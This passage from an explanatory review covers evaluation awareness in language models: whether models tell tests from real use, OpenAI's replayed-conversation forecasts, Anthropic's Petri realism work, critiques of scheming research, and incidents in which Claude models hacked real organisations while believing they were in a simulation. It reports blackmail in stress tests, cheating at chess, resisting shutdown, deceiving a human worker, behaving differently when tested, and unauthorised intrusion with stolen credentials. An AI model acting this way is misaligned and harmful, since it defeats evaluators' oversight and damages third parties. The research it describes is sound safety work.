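Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than its predecessors. The transcripts were different, so the 0.89 can't be compared directly with the human score of 0.92.

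The result also depends on which questions researchers ask. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions, such as whether the person making the request seemed to have a real need, and used the best ones for each model, at most five. Using a set chosen for one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08. On transcripts from GDPval, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive for the request, but nearly always did when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are reasonable, because GDPval's tasks come from real jobs but reach the model through a benchmark.

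A model's writing style also affects how lifelike its conversations seem. Every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge rated conversations with Claude as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models. Among real conversations, the choice of model accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings, when ideally it would account for none. A study that takes its real conversations mostly from one company's models is partly measuring whether judges recognise that company's style.

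Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overstates what it would notice unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the resulting score as an upper limit, assuming that models answer honestly. The suspicions that models voice unprompted give a lower limit. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found in August 2026 that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it.

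Some evidence suggests that models act on their awareness of being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models working for a fictional company could blackmail an employee to protect their goals. Claude did so less often when it stated that it was in a test and more often when it stated that the situation was real. This is only a correlation, since something else about those runs may have led to both the statement and the behaviour. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to awareness changed how models behaved in safety tests.

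In early 2026, according to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment.

### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI began doing this with its "production evaluations" and described a larger version in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a reply instead. It counts how often the new replies show each kind of bad behaviour to predict how often they will occur after release, then checks the prediction against real traffic.

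This nearly removed the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests.

The forecasts were useful but rough. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. It registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. Before release, the method would also have revealed a new fault in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

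Replaying ordinary conversations can't reveal much about very rare behaviour. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing an example. Some of the worst failures may be that rare, or may need circumstances that today's users never create, so OpenAI also keeps its deliberately difficult tests.

Outside researchers are at a disadvantage because they don't have the company's conversations. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replaying one company's conversations with another company's model creates another problem. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, judges' ratings depended on which model had written the original. This matters less for OpenAI's own forecasts, because OpenAI replayed one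 model's conversations with a closely related model.

### More believable scenarios

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so researchers have to create them. Anthropic does this with Petri, a tool in which an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates the environment while a "judge" model scores the result. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried two ways to make the scenarios more realistic. Researchers rewrote the auditor's instructions, adding names, places and background so that it had less to make up. They also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if one seems implausible. They measured how much less often Claude models said they were in a test:

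| Change | Median relative drop |
|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

With both changes, a model that voiced suspicion in 40% of audits would do so in about 21%. Anthropic expects that unspoken awareness fell too but has no firm evidence of this.

The classifier can't remove every clue, because the test needs some of them. A scenario about misusing secret information has to give the model secret information, even if that looks odd. To make the scenarios more realistic, the researchers had also moved opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some models seem not to have noticed these opportunities, and a model that misses one gets the same good score as a model that resists it.

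In later research, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. A judge then found the audit more realistic than a real transcript in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks to get a better score didn't change significantly. Most models in the Petri 2.0 tests also misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. Awareness of being tested may have little effect on these behaviours, or the audits may still have been too artificial for the difference to appear.

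Another approach is to train models to behave the same way in tests as in use, even when they recognise a test. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* reports that such training closed 70% to 100% of the gap between test and deployment behaviour in five cases. This could be more durable than continually making tests harder to recognise. However, checking that the training has worked on a new model requires at least one test that the model doesn't recognise.

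### Lessons from a chimp

Much of the concern about conduct is that models might scheme, secretly pursuing goals that their developers don't want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at AISI and take the risk seriously, but they think the evidence was too weak to support strong claims either way.

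The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and people took this as a new phrase without asking how often such a combination would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded all of Nim Chimpsky's exchanges with his trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

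Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a proper control condition. In one, models played chess against a much stronger program, and the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although a bad move would look the same. The finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games doesn't have this problem. In shutdown studies, a model gets conflicting instructions to finish its work and to let itself be switched off, and it sometimes follows the first. Summerfield and colleagues suggest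 testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver just as often without seeming dangerous.

They also criticise Needham and colleagues, arguing that sorting other people's transcripts doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. This is a fair objection to the paper's title. It is less damaging to the worry that models behave differently in tests, because models have since raised the possibility that they were being tested during their own tests, and changing the related internal signals has changed their behaviour. If a model's behaviour changes, it doesn't matter to an evaluator whether the model "knows" anything in the human sense.

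A contrived scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, since that takes only one clear case. A well-known experiment on insider trading was presented as exactly that. Anthropic likewise presents its blackmail scenarios as stress tests meant to give early warning, and thinks it unlikely that any of them would occur in exactly that form. Such studies are not evidence of how often models will misbehave at work.

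Newer studies have more of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. *DecepEval* (2026) has more than 1,500 test items on deception and compares a neutral version of each with one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. If a model deceives more often in the altered version, the researchers can attribute the difference to what they added. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) separates the choice between protecting a goal and avoiding harm from the story around it, and presents the same choice in three ways, which is close to the dessert test.

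### People in the same scenarios

Needham and colleagues' human baseline measures how well people spot a test. To get a human baseline for conduct, researchers would give each person the same role, goal and emails as the model and count how many chose blackmail.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial baseline of this kind. In its experiments, people gave instructions for tasks that rewarded cheating. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. But this comparison measures obedience, whereas the blackmail scenarios test whether a model will do something harmful that nobody asked for. Participants also know they are in an experiment, so evaluation awareness can affect the human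 score too.

A human baseline for the blackmail scenario would be most useful as a control. If most people also chose blackmail because they took the exercise for a game with one obvious move, the scenario would reveal little about a model's character. If hardly anyone did, it would be harder to attribute a model's blackmail to the way the scenario was written.

Average human behaviour would be a poor standard for deciding whether a model is safe because, as with hacking, a model can run in many copies. If a person and a model would each commit blackmail at one opportunity in 10,000, most people would meet too few opportunities ever to do it, but a model that met a million would do it about 100 times. Employers don't base their rules about blackmail on the average employee's behaviour either.

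### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When it found signs of the real internet, it usually took them as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

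Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so at only 1% of its steps. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the fresh copies were answering a direct question and hadn't read the false statement about internet access, while the 1% counts only what the model mentioned unprompted. Still, the gap is strong evidence that the model could recognise the signs and that its situation led it to discount them.

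To test whether the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. At that point in the incident, it stopped pursuing the upload only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet.

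Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic reran that incident too:

| Added to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

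More realism would not have prevented this attack, but clear limits probably would have.

The other two incidents were less alarming in some respects. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the scenario. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon its task, but the command to do so didn't work. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in any of the four incidents.

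The company's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against reading a model's written reasoning as its thoughts, mainly because doing so can make a model look sinister, but in this case it made the models look more innocent than the later evidence suggests.

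Anthropic suggests that training may be partly responsible, because models spend so much of it in simulations. Suppose that one environment in 1,000 is real and a model finds evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear in a real environment than in a simulation. The chance that this environment is real is still only about 9%. It would be reasonable for the model to doubt that the environment is real, but not to attack a company that has a 9% chance of existing. Experience of simulations can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct, though, because the fresh copies had the same training.

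Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed the problem. None had combined conflicting signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When the company built such a scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. This time the situation was fake, so the test can't show how often the newer models would take such actions against a real company.

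### The cost of realism

The easiest way to make a test realistic is to connect it to the real world. AISI did this deliberately in the test of Mythos 5 described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Isolating the test isn't always enough. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Containment therefore has to guard against both the model and configuration errors. Tests of hacking also usually run without the safeguards that released models have.

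Simulated tools offer a compromise. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used coding agents, it had another model simulate the live systems, because real access would have been difficult and possibly dangerous. At first, a judge picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some data, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Simulation may not work as well for hacking tests like Anthropic's, where a single run involved 10 to 34 hours of work and the model could go anywhere on the internet.

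Better simulations could also make the opposite mistake, taking a real setting for a test, more common. A model that has encountered many convincing fake companies has more reason to suspect that a real one is fake. Realistic tests therefore need to reward models for holding back when they can't tell whether a setting is real.

Evaluators can also state what a model is allowed to access, which none of the instructions in the four incidents did. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Instructions therefore can't replace a secure environment.
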